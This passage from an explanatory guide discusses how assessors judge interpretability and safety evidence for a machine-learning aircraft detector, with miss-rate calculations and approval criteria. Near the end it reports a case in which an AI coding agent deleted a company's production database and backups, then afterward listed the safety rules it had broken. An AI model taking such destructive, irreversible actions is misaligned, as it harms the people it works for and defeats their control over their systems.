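- The context is right, because the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, because that audience can understand it.

Interpretability can apply to the network, part of it or the whole system, and Ward and Habli's example applies it to the whole system. DeepMind built a system of two neural networks to diagnose eye disease. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic, and they see the map with every diagnosis. Ward and Habli accept this as suitable interpretability for clinicians even though nobody has interpreted either network.

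This example gives only limited support to an applicant who might cite it to justify explaining the whole system and nothing else. Ward and Habli's claim is about what clinicians can understand, and they make it as part of a wider assurance case. They call the explanation faithful by definition because it is the system's own structure. That structure guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the map, but not that the second network weighs the tissues as a clinician would.

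A clinician can also compare the map with the scan and notice something the first network left out. The pilot's display doesn't allow this check because it shows only the aircraft that the detector found.

For the aircraft detector, the blanks look very different depending on who needs the explanation:

| Blank in the pattern | For the pilot | For the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What to interpret | The whole system | The detection network |
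| Method | The log, the rules and a picture of the object | Validated saliency maps, concept analysis and altered images |
| Time | During the flight | Before approval and after each retraining |
| Setting | Cockpit | Review of the safety case |
| Format | Symbols and a few words | Maps with scores, the method's own error rate and the failed cases |

An applicant who fills in the pilot's column perfectly has still left the assessor's column empty.

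Ward and Habli wanted practitioners to try the pattern and suggest improvements, but published discussion since then seems to consist mainly of citations. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) includes it, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it as a source. These citations don't show that the pattern works in practice.

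Habli also co-wrote the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues. For both the ranking of inputs and the counterfactuals, its safety argument usefully separates the claim that the choice of method is reasonable from the claim that the result supports the point. The first claim is easy to neglect. Experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues indicated that developers often choose a method because it is easy to use. SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, is common for this reason, although the experts doubted its reliability.

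### Six claims about the aircraft detector

The York pattern covers only interpretability. To judge the whole safety case, the assessor can divide "the detector is acceptably safe for this use" into six claims:

1. The detector's requirements follow from the hazards.
2. The detector stays below its permitted miss rate in the operating domain.
3. Its detections don't depend on spurious cues.
4. The system recognises when it has left the operating domain.
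5. The operator can act on the output.
6. Investigators can find out why a failure happened.

The worked example below uses the design and failure classes from Cima and colleagues, but the rates are invented and the verdicts aren't about the real product.

For claim 1, say that an aircraft on a collision course appears once in 100,000 flight hours. The authority accepts one hazardous failure in 10 million hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Missing such an aircraft without warning is hazardous for the pilot advisory and catastrophic for the autonomous version, so the permitted miss rates are

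advisory: (1 / 10,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 0.01, or 1 aircraft in 100;

autonomy: (1 / 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 0.0001, or 1 aircraft in 10,000.

The advisory's limit is a hundred times looser because its failure is classified on the assumption that the pilot keeps looking out for other aircraft. An applicant who also multiplied the detector's miss rate by the share of aircraft that pilots overlook would be counting the pilot's lookout twice.

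A numerical limit is only part of the requirement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that in practice the training data serve as the specification. So if the hazard analysis lists small drones as a threat, claim 1 has to cover whether the training images include enough of them.

Each kind of evidence contributes something different to the six claims:

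| Claim | System explanations | Component explanations | Testing and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Which detection errors would change the advice | Kinds of error nobody had listed, such as traffic cones | Hazard analysis and failure limits (main evidence) |
| 2. Miss rate | How the tracker copes with a miss, but not how often misses occur | Conditions that deserve more tests | Independent encounters across the domain (main evidence) |
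| 3. Spurious cues | Nothing, unless strange tracks raise suspicion | What the detector responds to, if the method is sound (main evidence for unsuspected cues) | Tests that add or remove a suspected cue |
| 4. Leaving the domain | What the system did after a warning | Unfamiliar inputs that simple measures overlook | Tests of the monitor on images from outside the domain (main evidence) |
| 5. Operator | What the system has detected and advises | Conditions in which pilots should look harder | Trials with realistic misses and false alarms (main evidence) |
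| 6. Investigation | Which part of the system failed, and when | Why the network failed, and what else could cause the same failure | Stored images and network versions, so that engineers can replay the failure |

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) offers a more formal way to match explanations to claims. The authors, who work at NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from four safety publications and checked whether each of six explanation methods produces the right type of output to meet them. One criterion calls for a chain of cause and effect from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A ranked list of important features can't meet it, however accurate the ranking, because the list doesn't show how one item leads to the next.

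A driving model's written reasons fully met only 3 of the 19 criteria and partly met 9. Grad-CAM maps fully met 2 and partly met 3. Structural causal models, diagrams of what influences what, did best, fully meeting 16 and partly meeting 3. These scores depend on a strict reading of the standards, and Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

An explanation of the right type can still be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, including fog and darkness, and fitted a causal model to the results. The model linked only three of the disturbances to a change in the car's path, but comparing the disturbed clips directly with the undisturbed ones showed an effect for all seven.

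Another of their results matters more for claim 6. A program trained on signals from later in the chain diagnosed the fault correctly about 30% of the time, no better than always giving the most common answer. This result comes from one benchmark on one driving model, but an investigator who has only the log of the tracker and the planner may be in a similar position.

### Removing the component explanations

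To find out how much the safety case depends on component explanations, the assessor can remove them and recheck each claim, assuming the applicant has done everything else well.

| Claim | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Stands | Stands, if there is also a strict limit on false alarms |
| 2. Miss rate | Stands after about 300 independent encounters without a miss | Stands only after about 30,000 |
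| 3. Spurious cues | Weaker, but tests of likely cues may be enough | Fails, unless a backup covers the misses and doesn't share the cue |
| 4. Leaving the domain | Stands if the monitor passes its tests, because the pilot can take over the lookout | Stands only if the aircraft also has a safe response to the warning |
| 5. Operator | Stands if trials confirm the pilot's lookout | Has no operator to apply to, so the flight computer's response has to be safe instead |
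| 6. Investigation | Stands in part | Stands in part |

The two versions differ most on claim 3. Suppose a cue is missing in a share q of encounters, and the detector then misses half the aircraft. This adds q / 2 to the miss rate. A cue missing in 2% of encounters (1 in 50) would use up the advisory version's whole limit, while 0.02% (1 in 5,000) would be enough for the autonomous version. Engineers can probably think of most things that change in 1 encounter out of 50 and test them, but hardly anyone could list everything that changes in 1 out of 5,000.

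Random testing is a slow way to find such a rare weakness, because it takes about 15,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of meeting even one aircraft without the cue. Explanations of the detector could reveal the weakness in ordinary encounters, since it also depends on the cue in the other 4,999 out of 5,000, when it gets the answer right. If inspectors could recognise this dependence in only one saliency map out of ten, about 30 maps would give them a 95% chance of finding it. Without the component explanations, they lose a potentially much faster way to find the fault.

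Even one in ten may be optimistic. A flashing light is part of the aircraft, so an inspector who saw a bright patch there might conclude that the detector was working properly. An inspector could also miss a cue that the detector used in only a few unusual images. Trials with planted cues would give a measured figure.

Claims 4 and 5 depend on who receives the output. A pilot who learns that the camera is outside its operating domain can go back to scanning the sky. An autonomous aircraft needs a prepared response, such as switching to another sensor or leaving the area.

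Putting a remote supervisor in charge of the autonomous version wouldn't automatically restore claim 5. The supervisor would have to meet the same conditions as a pilot, and Adelard warns that a person often serves as a "liability sink", responsible for errors that may be hard to identify. The applicant would need trials that include that supervisor, the actual communication delay and realistic misses.

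Claim 6 holds only partly for both versions because engineers can use the log to identify the faulty module but not to explain why the network failed. The applicant can reduce this problem by storing the original images and the exact network version for every incident. Engineers can then produce component explanations after an accident, even if the applicant supplied none for approval.

The assessor can also reverse the test by deleting the system explanations. Claims 2 and 3 hardly change. Claim 1 loses its evidence about which errors matter, claim 5 loses some of the information the pilot uses, and claim 6 loses the means of locating the faulty module.

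### Approval, restrictions or refusal

The pilot advisory could deserve full approval without component explanations. The applicant would need enough encounters from every part of the operating domain and would have to test many possible cues, including some proposed by outsiders. Trials would also have to show that pilots look outside as much with the display as without it.

Approval with restrictions seems more likely, because the evidence will usually be weak for some conditions. If the tests included few small aircraft near a low sun, the assessor could exclude those conditions from the operating domain. The pilot's instructions could state that other aircraft may be nearby even when the display shows none. The authority could also allow only a few aircraft to use the system at first and review every missed detection before allowing more.

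The UK's nuclear regulators have considered similar steps. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* lists recommendations from a regulatory trial, including phased deployment and a hazard analysis for each way of using the system. When a system moves to a new use, applicants should assume that the existing training data are no longer adequate. An airline that moved the detector from farmland to a coastal route would then need new evidence, even if the log and the avoidance rules stayed the same.

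The assessor should refuse the advisory if the trials show that pilots look outside much less when they have the display. The failure class and the limit of 1 miss in 100 would then both be wrong, and better explanations of the alerts wouldn't correct them. The assessor should also refuse it if the applicant can't show that the test encounters resemble those in service, because claim 2 would then have no support.

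EASA's current guidance may block even a good advisory. Aviation practice normally requires assurance level B where a failure is hazardous, and EASA doesn't yet accept learned components that contain items at that level. The applicant would have to justify classifying the failure as less severe.

Refusing the autonomous version is the right decision on this evidence, because claim 3 fails and system explanations do not repair it. Good component explanations would help with that claim, but the applicant would still need the 30,000 encounters and a safe response to warnings. According to the American Nuclear Society news report *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, an international project on AI in nuclear operations similarly found that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences.

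A restricted version might still be possible if the aircraft flew only where all traffic had to carry equipment that TCAS can detect, or if it had a conventional radar. The safety argument could then rest on TCAS or the radar instead of the camera. The assessor would examine that backup closely, including what happens when another aircraft's equipment fails. The limit on false alarms would still apply, because a false detection could trigger a dangerous descent. One remedy is to prevent the avoidance logic from commanding descents near the ground.

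### Signs of a bad substitution

Some safety cases switch from the detector to its explanations without admitting it. An applicant may, for example, present twenty saliency maps, each with a bright patch on a helicopter that the detector found. Nobody can tell from these how many maps the applicant discarded or what the maps of missed aircraft look like. The assessor should choose the cases from the full list of test encounters and ask: *what do the explanations show for every miss, and for a random sample of the correct detections?*

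A survey in which pilots call the explanations clear and convincing is another warning sign if the applicant uses it to support claim 2 or 3. Ward and Habli treat users' satisfaction with an explanation and its faithfulness to the model as separate things to evaluate. Satisfaction may help to show that the format is right, but it provides no information about the miss rate. *How often did these same pilots reject a false detection, or find an aircraft that the display had missed?*

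A monitor deserves less credit if it learned from the same images as the detector. If those images contain no aircraft with its light off, both may fail when one appears, and the log will contain neither a detection nor a warning. The nuclear industry has a strict rule about independence that an assessor could borrow. In material from EDF Energy that Stroud includes, a technique that counts towards the manufacturer's own quality evidence can't also count as independent confirmation. *Which data, labels and sensors do the detector and the monitor share, and how often do both fail on images that neither team has used?*

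Applicants may also offer an accurate account of a failure as if it were protection against the next one. Stroud gives an example from April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups. Asked to explain, it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. The list was accurate, but knowing the rules hadn't prevented the deletion. A perfect log entry for a missed aircraft would be just as late. *Which part of the system would have stopped this failure, and has anyone tested it?*

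The phrase "system-level" can hide a substitution in a single sentence. Stroud quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." An applicant might continue that the aircraft has excellent system-level explanations, and that the assessor therefore has the safety evidence that matters. But the phrase now refers to reasons for the aircraft's actions, while Leveson's point is about controlling hazards. If the applicant then cites CoDANN II, it changes meaning again, because there a system-level explanation is a general account of the learned model. The assessor can ask the applicant to replace the phrase with a plain description wherever it occurs: *does the conclusion still follow?*
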